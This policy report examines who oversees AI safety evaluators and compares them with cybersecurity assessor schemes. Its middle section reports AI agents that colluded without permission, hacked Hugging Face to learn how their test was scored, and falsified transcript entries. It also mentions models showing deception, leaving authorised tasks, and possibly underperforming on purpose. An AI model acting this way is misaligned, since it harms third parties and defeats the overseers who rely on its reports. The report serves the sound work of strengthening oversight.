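# Overseeing AI safety evaluators: the missing regulator and the options for creating one

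## Who tests AI systems for safety, and who checks the testers

An AI safety evaluation tests what an AI model can do, or tends to do, to judge the risk it poses. Typical evaluations test whether a model could deceive the people supervising it, break into a computer network or help a novice make a chemical weapon. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, run these tests themselves before release and sometimes let outsiders run more. (Laws usually define a frontier developer by the computing power it uses in training, and put heavier duties on companies above a revenue threshold.) Test results help a developer decide when to release a model and with which safeguards, and governments have begun to rely on them too.

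As of December 2026, no public body registers the organisations that do this testing, inspects their methods or disciplines them for bad work. Cybersecurity has such bodies for the firms and people who test or certify security. Several governments and legislatures have enacted or are considering something similar for AI.

### What an evaluation is, and what an audit is

In October 2026 Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI systems, published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), experts chose the questions, on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis procedures, and PhD-level reviewers checked them. The questions are "dual-use", meaning that the same procedure can yield a useful material or a dangerous one. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which typically got about half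 the questions right. The best got about 67%. Scale's researchers found no increase in refusals where the danger was high and the benefit low, although they had expected one. The models mostly answered even questions they had flagged as potentially dual-use.

The accuracy score is evidence of what the models can do, and the pattern of refusals is evidence of what they tend to do, but neither is enough to establish how dangerous they are. Governments worry about "uplift", the help a model gives a user beyond what that person already knows, and a good score on written questions does not show that a model could help a novice succeed in a laboratory. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, argues in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, an essay on the institutions that AI testing lacks, that a benchmark (a standardised test like DualChem) is only part of an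 evaluation. Evaluators also have to define the scope, choose the methods, analyse the results and report them.

Each of those steps leaves room for judgement and error. A model can give different answers to the same question, so a single run proves little. The score also depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out the most a model can do, for instance with better prompts, extra tools or repeated attempts. A tester who makes less effort will usually get a lower score, making the model look safer than it is. Scale kept its questions out of circulation because, as its policy head told FedScoop, models "overfit" to widely distributed tests. That is a sound reason, but the secrecy also prevents readers from checking whether the questions were any good.

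An audit checks whether a developer's practices and claims meet a stated rule or standard. Suppose a developer had promised to run a chemistry test before every release and to add safeguards if a model scored above some level. An audit would establish whether the developer ran the test before each release, reported the score accurately and added any safeguards required. Testing and auditing overlap, since an audit may include running the test again. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, in *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024), counted audits as one kind of independent evaluation and listed two uses for such work: verifying claims about a system and measuring it against outside benchmarks. Commercial usage is looser still. Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN told Fathom that terms like "AI audit" have so many meanings that it is almost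 impossible to know what people are talking about. The plain word for an organisation or team that does testing or auditing is "evaluator", though some US laws say "auditor".

Anyone deciding how far to trust a safety claim has to consider the developer that built the model, the evaluator that tested the model or audited the developer, and the oversight body responsible for the quality of evaluators.

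### Developers

The present system is built on in-house evaluations, which developers run on their own models. Their role comes largely from safety policies that the companies wrote for themselves. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found capability thresholds in nine of these policies, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which the developer commits to stronger precautions. The developer's own staff usually determine whether a new model has reached it.

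An in-house team can test a model without permission from anyone outside the company. It can work on the model for weeks before outsiders know it exists, and it can see training records and early versions that are never released. Companies and campaigners who wrote to NTIA valued internal tests because they find risks early and give independent evaluators something to examine. But the team reports to managers who want to sell the product.

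The European Union gives developers some guidance on staffing safety evaluations in its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which accompanies the AI Act. METR (2025) wrote a template for companies following the Code, with headings for the qualifications of evaluation teams, the resources they need and the use of independent external assessors. The developer is responsible for arranging and describing these.

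### Evaluators outside the company

A third-party evaluation is one run by an organisation separate from the developer, whoever pays for it. The best-known evaluators are small and specialised. METR, a nonprofit research institute in Berkeley, tests for autonomous replication, roughly a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. Apollo Research, in London, looks for deception and scheming. CEPA, the Center for European Policy Analysis, says evaluators specialise because different risks call for different kinds of expertise. Other evaluators include private firms such as Scale AI, and organisations such as Humane Intelligence and BABL AI that mostly serve businesses using AI.

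None of these evaluators has official power. An unreleased model is kept on the developer's computers, so METR or Apollo can test it only if the developer agrees, and on terms the developer sets. Fathom notes that the access an evaluator gets shapes its whole methodology. Testing becomes easier after release, because outsiders can use the model as customers do. If the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), anyone with enough hardware can test it without asking.

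Governments have their own evaluators. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was set up in November 2023, the month of the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park. It is a directorate of a government department, and its website describes it as a research organisation. It has evaluated more than 30 frontier models. According to CEPA, the institute found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all before releasing the model in 2025.

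AISI can test models, publish its findings and advise, but it cannot demand a model or block a release. Its access depends on the goodwill of the companies and, as became clear in the autumn of 2026, of the US government. In September, Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reported that the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before companies shared new models with partners. Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI for the second time within a month. On October 11 the Telegraph said that Washington had dropped the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) put the interruption at 17 days.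 A frontier model can come out even in that short time, and AISI had no legal means of objecting.

The American counterpart began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by October 2026 was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. NIST's official page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists its tasks as making voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, leading unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and helping industry write voluntary standards. The page also lists guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad, an unusual duty for a safety tester. CDO Magazine's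 *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reported agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover testing before release.

CAISSI also works with the companies' consent, and it is closer to politics than its place in a standards agency suggests. In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The next month, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

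A presidential order of June 2026 set up a separate, classified process for much of the US government's testing of AI hacking ability. Participating developers offer the government a powerful model for up to 30 days before trusted partners get it. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported that the administration settled the details in August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders have little basis for judging whether the tests are good.

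### The empty layer

Nobody oversees these evaluators as a group. Sullivan told Fathom that when companies put goods on the market, audit firms and certification bodies evaluate them, and accreditors oversee those evaluators to make sure "everyone is playing the game by the right rules". Fathom found nothing equivalent in AI. The field has no shared definition of independence or conflict of interest, no agreement on what a complete evaluation contains, and no reliable way for clients to tell a competent evaluator from one that only seems competent. Shea Brown, the head of BABL AI, says clients can check little beyond the staff's LinkedIn profiles. Large companies turn to one of a few evaluators whose names they already know.

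Fathom and the people it interviewed want this infrastructure built, and some of them would gain business from it, so their diagnosis deserves a little caution. But the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which has no such interest, found much the same thing in Britain. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of independent verification of safety claims among ten gaps in the UK's arrangements, and says that AISI "is not a regulator". The verification gap concerns checks on developers rather than on evaluators, but if nobody has to verify developers' claims, there has been little pressure to decide who is fit to verify them.

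An oversight body would have four functions, which are easiest to see with an imaginary firm that wants to sell chemistry evaluations.

The oversight body first examines a firm's staff, equipment and financial ties to developers, then decides whether to recognise it as an evaluator. No authority does this for AI evaluators today.

Setting standards means stating how many attempts per question a competent chemistry evaluation must include, how much elicitation it must do, and what its report must disclose. Some work on this exists, but evaluators are free to ignore it. CAISSI has drafted guidance on evaluating uplift, and NIST is taking public comments on it until February 22, 2027. AISI gives away its testing software, Inspect, which other national institutes and independent evaluators already use.

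Inspection of methods means examining how the firm reached a particular result, including by rerunning some of its tests. The purpose is to check the firm's work rather than to evaluate the model. If the firm reports a score of 40%, for example, the inspector wants to know whether that score reflects the model or the firm's lack of effort.

When an inspector finds bad work, the sanctions range from a warning to a fine or removal from the list. At present the only penalty is losing customers, and a developer can drop an evaluator for being strict as easily as for being careless.

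One body need not perform all four functions, and there is a case for dividing them. The presidential order of June lets the director of the National Security Agency both set the standard for a "covered frontier model" and decide which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that this leaves no qualified outsider to catch mistakes. The objection is about classifying models, but it would apply equally to a body that judged evaluators by its own rules. The functions do depend on one another, however. Without a standard, inspectors can only offer their opinion against the firm's, and if nobody inspects the evaluators on a list, it soon includes anyone who applies.

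### Registration, licence and accreditation

Admission can take several legal forms, which public debate often confuses. Registration is entry on an official list, and may require proof of competence or only a name, an address and a fee. A licence is official permission to do a kind of work that is illegal without it. Accreditation is a recognised body's formal confirmation that an evaluator is competent to do a named kind of work. Our chemistry firm might be accredited to test for chemical uplift but not for deception.

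A legislature could combine these forms by licensing only accredited firms, or by opening a register to everyone and marking the accredited entries. Brown would build accreditation first, because it addresses the client's difficulty directly. Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose something similar for Britain, in which AISI would help write the requirements and the UK Accreditation Service would certify the firms that meet them. That would require a wider mandate for AISI, and therefore a political decision.

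American lawmakers now use the term "independent verification organisation" (IVO) for a private evaluator that government has designated or licensed. California enacted two laws in September, one for IVOs and one for a registry of auditors (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). Illinois has required audits of large frontier developers, and the FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US Congress, would license private evaluators. In Britain, the Joint Committee on Human Rights has called for a new oversight body with enforcement powers (Woollacott, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, 2026), but the government has no bill before Parliament.

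Demand for evaluators may arrive well before any of this. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reported that on December 3 the US administration's AI task force and company leaders set an end-of-month deadline for hiring external safety auditors. The accord behind the deadline is nonbinding, but if the companies keep to it, they will choose their auditors at least a year before California has to designate its first IVO.

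**Oversight of AI evaluators: the position in December 2026**

| Jurisdiction | Measure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California | Designation of IVOs (SB 813) and a registry of auditors (AB 1405) | Enacted September 2026; not yet operating (due by 2028 and 2029) |
| Illinois | Yearly independent audits of large frontier developers | Enacted July 2026; audits start in 2028 |
| US federal | FRONTIER Act, to license private evaluators | Pending; CAISSI's voluntary testing of models is operating |
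| United Kingdom | No law on frontier AI or its evaluators | No government bill; AISI's voluntary testing of models is operating |
| European Union | Code of Practice with provisions on evaluation teams and external assessors | Operating; the commitments fall on developers, and the Code creates no register of evaluators |

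## What goes unchecked when developers test their own models

Suppose a developer announces that its new model is "below the danger threshold" and so needs no stronger precautions under the company's own policy. The company's staff set that threshold. They also chose which version of the model to test, when to test it, which tests to run, how much effort to put into eliciting the model's capabilities and what to publish. Each of these choices can make a worrying model look safe even if nobody lies, and outsiders can check very little of the process.

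### The choices behind one result

Developers run models they never sell, and they sometimes switch off safeguards for a test. A test result may therefore describe a different model from the one customers get or the one staff use inside the company. An outside tester normally works through an API, a connection that sends questions to the model and returns its answers, and has to trust the developer about which model is answering. Even after release, outsiders have no access to the internal versions.

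Outsiders can see which tests a developer chose only if the developer lists them, and they can rerun only those whose questions are public. Even evaluators with early access rely on the developer. When METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, most of its evidence came from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR added a few tests of its own during 10 business days of access. Three weeks later, METR (2026) ran five tasks on Claude Opus 5.5 over the same length of time, and said it was not trying to verify whether Anthropic had complied with any particular threshold. A reader who learned that an outside evaluator had tested the model before release could easily assume that the evaluator had verified compliance.

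Elicitation leaves even fewer traces, because a score looks the same whether the testers tried hard or gave up early. Evaluators have dealt with this partly by asking developers about it. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes an "assurance checklist" that OpenAI filled in when METR tested GPT-5, and the answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. METR also did its own check by using AI to search the model's reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance, but the checklist still relies on the developer's word. Customers cannot match a developer's effort after release either. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI let some models reason at far greater length in one set of hacking tests than its products allow.

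Outsiders can inspect the threshold because companies publish the policies that contain it, but companies can also change it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, listed updated thresholds for the automation of AI research and for the development of new biological and chemical weapons. There may be good reasons to change a threshold as knowledge improves. An outsider can compare the old wording with the new, but will struggle to show that the new level is wrong. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the science of losing control of AI is too young to offer settled methods, and that companies do not make standardised claims that anyone could cleanly verify.

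Timing matters because models improve between the test and the day the public reads about it. Anthropic's August report covered events up to July 15. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that this delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed long. METR's review of one part of the report came out on November 5, almost four months after the cut-off. Outsiders can find these dates in the documents, but not when staff began using a model internally or whether testing had finished by then.

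It is hard to see what a developer leaves out, but METR read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report, which allows a rare comparison. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just under two, and it thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, but a speed-up of more than two still seemed plausible to it. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

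METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public sentence was consistent with the company's best estimate, but readers could not tell from it alone how close to two that estimate was.

METR had disagreed with Anthropic on this subject before. In February, Anthropic argued that its models automating research posed very little risk of catastrophe. In METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, evaluators who had seen non-public material judged that the company's report did not adequately support that conclusion. METR (2026) published both the original review and an updated version in May, and expected Anthropic to revise its public report in line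 with the update. Both disagreements became public because Anthropic had chosen to share private material and let METR publish its opinion.

### The investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability worked together without permission and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (An agent is a model set up to carry out long tasks by itself.) OpenAI was slow to notice. Forlini reported that Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16 and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until July 20.

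OpenAI then asked outsiders to examine how the agents had behaved. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR did the work with Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research. They agreed on terms on July 29 and published their findings on August 26. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes those terms in enough detail for readers to judge them.

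OpenAI defined the period under investigation as June 26 to July 13, and almost everything the team reviewed dated from July 7 to 13. By OpenAI's own account, agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and the compromise of the company's infrastructure continued after July 13, but the team could not investigate either. The agreement limited the team to seven questions, which covered the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration and, at OpenAI's request, whether the hacking test had itself contributed to the behaviour. It excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the company's own investigation and its planned fixes.

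The original plan allowed two days on OpenAI's premises, but OpenAI invited the team back twice, making six days in all, and the extra visits greatly improved the evidence. On the first two visits, the team worked from about 285 transcripts of what each agent thought and did, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. After the team pointed out that this set might be incomplete, OpenAI supplied an overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board.

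To test how complete the new collection was, the team then drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. It concluded that the agents in its collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. An oversight body could use the same method to check whether a developer had handed over everything, provided the body had two sets of records to compare.

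The investigators took no payment, in line with METR's usual policy, but they accepted free use of OpenAI's models and estimate they used about $400,000 in credits. They needed the models because they had about 1,300 transcripts to review, many of them millions of tokens (word fragments) long, and about 1.2 million entries from the message board. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

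OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of its scope and terms. Wijk and colleagues had included more than 100 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning in a private report to the company. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so the team paraphrased some of the rest. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained the main model. The team adjusted structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. The team said OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to the conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text.

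### What the investigators could not establish

The most serious gap was that the investigators could not use the internal research model that ran about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said that its own researchers had no access to it either. Without the model, the investigators could not repeat the situation with one condition changed to see what had caused the behaviour. The agreed questions also left out those that matter most for deciding whether OpenAI's next model is safe: whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how the behaviour had arisen in training.

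Most transcripts also lacked small pieces, and in about 7% of transcripts, agents had falsified some entries. Wijk and colleagues found only falsifications that were small experiments and easy to spot, but could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the transcripts, and the team saw no sign that it had.

The three-person team had too much material to read, so it gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had itself taken part in the attack. Those agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The team caught a number of errors, some of them late, and expected that it had missed others. It found that the model often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, which may have made that agent's conduct look better than it was. The team could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled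 it.

*OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that the team warned its dependence on AI could weaken the investigation, but also judged that it could not have done the work in the time it had without AI. Repeating a sample of the analysis with another company's model would give a future investigation some protection.

### Was it independent?

Critics of the arrangement objected that the company under investigation had chosen the dates, agreed the questions and held a right to redact the answers. It could also decline to invite the same investigators next time. The investigators, Wijk and colleagues, wrote that they knew their work might discourage developers from calling in outsiders after future incidents, and that this had affected their judgement during drafting, editing and redaction. They still stood by their substantive conclusions.

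METR had made a similar admission about an earlier project, in which several developers shared internal models and information. It explained in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its need for good relations with companies had shaped the process. It had offered them a "silent exit", set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and in some cases held back an unflattering claim. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but readers cannot correct for claims they never saw.

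METR and Redwood, as outsiders, nevertheless learned and published much that OpenAI had not. thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, found their report far more revealing than OpenAI's own, which had disappointed him by mostly leaving open the questions he cared about. Forlini noted that OpenAI's 37-page report omitted the specific prompt its researchers had given the agents. The 91-page report from METR and Redwood found that the agents had broken in mainly to find out how their test was scored, rather than to steal the answers, as was commonly believed.

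The investigators also found a defect in the test, a benchmark called ExploitGym. Its creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken into as the task requires, and the investigators concluded that impossible tasks led agents to look for ways to cheat. The defect also affects ordinary safety results, because a model that completed every feasible task would still fail about a third of such a test, and a reader who did not know this would underestimate the model's abilities.

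Despite the poor terms, the report is useful evidence about one week at OpenAI, but it does not verify the company's safety.

METR had asked for much more before the work at OpenAI began, in a proposal described in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Developers would log incidents in which agents misbehave and investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the investigations. METR based its case partly on the 44 incidents it had already documented in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. It also argued that a developer's planned fix will work reliably only if it addresses the cause of the behaviour, and that outsiders cannot tell from a description of the event whether it does.

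METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved in an incident, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar episodes. At OpenAI, the investigators got the transcripts and interviewed staff, but could not run the main model or study its training. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

### More access, less published

Anthropic went further that autumn, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reported that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR again took no payment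 but accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

METR could publish its main conclusions, but much less of the reasoning behind them. It disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing.

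By contrast, Anthropic removed nothing from a much lighter review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), though it had the right to veto or redact it. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and evaluators who see little confidential information have less of it to leave out.

**Terms of five outside reviews, 2026**

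| Subject | Time and access | Developer's control over the text | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 before release | 10 business days with the model; mainly information from Anthropic | Could review and edit; METR approved the final text | METR |
| Claude Opus 5.5 before release | 10 business days with the model; five tasks | Could review and edit; METR approved the final text | METR |
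| Misalignment section of Anthropic's August report | Internal report only | Could veto or redact; made no redactions | Jurkovic and colleagues |
| OpenAI agents in the Hugging Face incident | Six days on the premises; no use of the main model | Could redact non-public information; redacted some | Wijk and colleagues |
| Speed of AI research at Anthropic | Eleven weeks; interviews and internal data | Could redact non-public information; redacted most of the key evidence | METR |

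Deep access gives evaluators better grounds for their conclusions, but the public then has to trust the evaluator as well as the developer, and no oversight body inspects the evaluator's work.

### Evaluators with less access

METR is unusually well placed among evaluators. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) studied evaluators with much less influence over developers than METR has. They asked who designs a test and who controls the computing power, data and model access it needs. From more than 200 candidate sources, they found 12 African evaluation projects, carried out between 2022 and 2025, that met their criteria. They also examined the roles of ten member institutes in three joint tests run by an international network of government AI safety institutes.

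Only two of the 12 projects were highly independent, and in both the African team controlled the resources as well as the design. Teams that designed a test but depended on others to run it were at most partly independent. No project documented access to the inner workings of a proprietary model, or to any model before its release, so the findings came too late to influence the decision to release.

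Adan and colleagues also compared the projects with AEF-1, a standard that lists minimum conditions for an independent evaluation, such as sufficient access, resources and freedom of analysis. They could apply it to eight evaluations, none of which documented all the conditions. They add that few academic evaluations anywhere would do so.

In the joint tests, the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya contributed new tasks on fraud and phishing to the most recent exercise, but there is no record of Kenya running a model in any of the tests. There is no record of Canada running one either, so national wealth cannot fully explain which countries run the models.

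Twelve projects are a small sample, and the study relies on published documents, which may not mention everything a team was able to do. As Adan and colleagues acknowledge, their definition of independence includes the ability to run and repeat tests, so some link with control of resources was bound to appear. The distinction is still useful and fits the investigation at OpenAI well, where the team chose how to analyse the material but OpenAI controlled the data, computing power and model. Adan and colleagues count free credits from a provider as only partial control, because the provider can withdraw them.

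Reuel and colleagues (2025) mapped who evaluates the social effects of AI and found that people from the Global South were consistently underrepresented. Researchers who test models without the developer's approval risk losing their access or facing legal threats. Longpre and colleagues (2024) therefore called for a "safe harbour" to protect evaluators from such reprisals.

### The case for testing in-house

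Despite these weaknesses, outside evaluators could not simply replace a developer's own team. The developer's staff see training records and unreleased versions, and they can follow up a strange result the same afternoon. At OpenAI, the outside team had to request each new dataset. Anthropic acknowledged this difference when it said it aimed to close the gap between what evaluators understand about a company's systems and what the company understands.

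In-house teams are also faster. They can test a model during training, when a fault may be easier to correct, whereas an outside evaluator might get 10 business days just before release. If every model had to wait for an investigation lasting weeks or months, developers would have a strong reason not to request one.

Security is another argument for keeping testing in-house. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of the information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of training, is commercially sensitive. Each outsider with access to an unreleased model also adds a way for secrets to leak. Security is a good reason not to publish everything but a weaker reason to refuse confidential inspection, and Anthropic itself responded to the problem by giving outside evaluators deep access.

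The best evidence that in-house tests can restrain a developer came in September 2026, when OpenAI shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model, planned for release in October. Reuters reported that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, attributed the decision to the model's failure to meet the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model showed more deception and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

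But one cancelled release is weak evidence about the tests as a whole. The public hears about the models that a developer announces it has held back, but doesn't know how many doubtful ones passed. OpenAI was also applying its own standards, two months after an incident had drawn worldwide attention to its testing. Nobody outside the company can tell whether it would have made the same decision without that attention, or whether a model that narrowly passed would have failed a stricter test.

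Full access also does not guarantee that anyone checks. In July OpenAI had every log it needed, but its monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the test, and Hugging Face announced the break-in before OpenAI knew it was the cause. Forlini quotes the company's admission that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

Voluntary checks can also go unused. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, part of the company's governance structure, had the authority to request an external review of the August report, but thezvi noted that it had not.

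The advantages of in-house testing therefore justify keeping it, but not leaving it unexamined. Statistical checks can find some errors using only the test records, if the developer hands them over. An oversight body that needed a developer's invitation would face the same limits as the team at OpenAI, which is the main argument for giving it a legal right of access.

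## How cybersecurity assessors are registered and inspected

Shops that take card payments, companies that sell cloud computing to the US government and contractors that hold military information all have to show that their computer systems are secure. Many hire an outside firm, called an assessor, to check. In each market, a body approves assessors, reviews their work and can revoke their approval. These schemes are the nearest working models for a body that would oversee AI evaluators.

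### Who runs the schemes

The card industry's scheme is the oldest of the three. The PCI Security Standards Council, founded in 2006, has payment card brands among its members and writes and maintains the industry's rules for protecting card data. It approves firms called Qualified Security Assessors, or QSAs, which visit merchants, banks and payment processors and report whether they follow the rules. The Council also trains the assessors, publishes the list of approved firms, inspects their files and removes those that fail. It earns fees from the firms it oversees.

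FedRAMP, a US government programme, certifies cloud services for federal agencies. It leaves most of the checking of assessors to a private accreditor, the American Association for Laboratory Accreditation (A2LA). According to A2LA, a firm must spend at least a year in A2LA's inspection programme before it can seek FedRAMP recognition. A2LA then assesses the firm and makes a recommendation, and FedRAMP decides whether to recognise it. Under rules that took effect in July, FedRAMP must refuse reports from any assessor it has not recognised (FedRAMP, 2026).

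The Pentagon's scheme, Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), divides the work among more organisations. It covers contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified information, many of which must meet 110 security requirements written by NIST. A nonprofit called the Cyber AB authorises the assessor firms, and ISACA, a professional association, certifies the individuals. Government staff check the assessor firms' own security against the same 110 requirements that the firms will use to assess contractors. In August, The Cyber AB (2026) counted more than 110 assessor firms, about 80% of them small businesses.

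Any American firm may sell a security assessment without a licence, but under these three schemes a client that needs an official result must hire a recognised assessor. Singapore's Cybersecurity Act is stricter and makes it an offence to sell penetration testing without a licence. In penetration testing, hired hackers attack a client's systems to find the weak points. In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre approves companies to test government systems under the CHECK scheme, while CREST, a private membership body, accredits testing firms for the wider market.

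**Three American schemes for cybersecurity assessors**

| | Card payments (QSA) | Federal cloud services (FedRAMP) | Defence contractors (CMMC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run by | PCI Security Standards Council, an industry body | FedRAMP, with A2LA as accreditor | The Pentagon, with the Cyber AB (firms) and ISACA (individuals) |
| Entry for firms | A year of security audits or three separate ones; two client references; insurance; conflict-of-interest policy | A year in A2LA's own programme; accreditation to an international inspection standard | Twelve requirements, including background and foreign-ownership checks, insurance and a government check of the firm's own security |
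| Entry for individuals | A year's experience in each of five fields; two professional certificates; yearly training and exam | Qualifications that A2LA lays down for each role | Certification through ISACA |
| Inspection | Yearly questionnaire; audits of files and site visits whenever the Council chooses | Yearly review; full reassessment every two years | Certified quality lead in each firm; Cyber AB enforces a code of conduct |
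| Sanctions | Public "In Remediation" status; revocation | 75 days to fix faults, then public remediation status; revocation, permanent after the second | Enforcement of the code by the Cyber AB |
| Size | 7,539 people trained, across all the Council's programmes | Public list on the FedRAMP Marketplace | Over 110 firms and 1,100 certified assessors |
| Fees | US market: $29,000 to join, then $14,500 a year; training extra | A2LA quotes a price to each applicant | Application and activation fees |

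The number of people trained comes from the PCI Security Standards Council's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) and includes many who are not QSAs, since the Council maintains 15 standards. The prices come from the Council's *PCI SSC Programs Fee Schedule*, which also lists fees of $3,600 to train each new assessor and $2,200 a year to retrain them. A firm with one assessor therefore pays $32,600 in its first year in the United States and $16,700 in each later year. It pays again for each additional region where it wants to work.

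### From application to removal

The card scheme has the most complete public procedure, set out in the PCI Security Standards Council's *Qualification Requirements For Qualified Security Assessors (QSA)* (2021). A firm starts by signing the Council's standard agreement unaltered and mailing it with its application. The Council has no statutory authority, so its power to inspect firms, charge them fees and remove them comes from this agreement.

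An applicant firm must disclose any allegation or conviction of fraud or other crime, and any earlier loss of a Council qualification. The Council can reject a firm for misconduct in the previous three years. The firm also describes how it keeps its judgement independent. It may not assess a company that it controls or holds any investment in, and it must disclose in its report any security products the client uses that the firm makes or manages.

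The Council approves individuals separately. Besides the experience and certificates in the table, each assessor needs a clean background check, and a felony conviction disqualifies a candidate. Assessors take training and an exam every year, and anyone who fails may not lead an assessment until they pass. A firm with at least two years in the scheme can take on associates with less experience. Each associate must have a mentor who has led assessments for at least three clients in the past three years, and no mentor may have more than three associates.

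Once on the list, the firm can sell assessments. A qualified assessor is on the client's site for the whole visit, and only qualified staff may decide the scope and choose which systems to sample. An officer of the firm then certifies that the team followed the standard's procedures "without deviation". A qualified colleague who did not do the assessment reviews the work. Before releasing the final report, the firm must confirm that it has stored the evidence, including interview notes, screenshots, configuration files and test results. It keeps the evidence for at least three years and gives it to the Council on request.

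The Council's quality team monitors firms through a yearly questionnaire and can audit any of them at any time, with the firm paying for site visits. The team chooses which material the firm must send, typically some compliance reports with client details redacted, the working papers behind them and the firm's quality manual. Reviewers check whether the firm has documented its quality procedures and follows them, and whether its work meets a baseline standard. They review documents and do not retest the client's systems.

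Complaints are another source of information. Assessors must tell each client about a feedback form, and bad feedback can count against a firm at its yearly renewal. Clients will complain about an assessor who is rude or late, but they have little reason to complain about one who passed them too easily.

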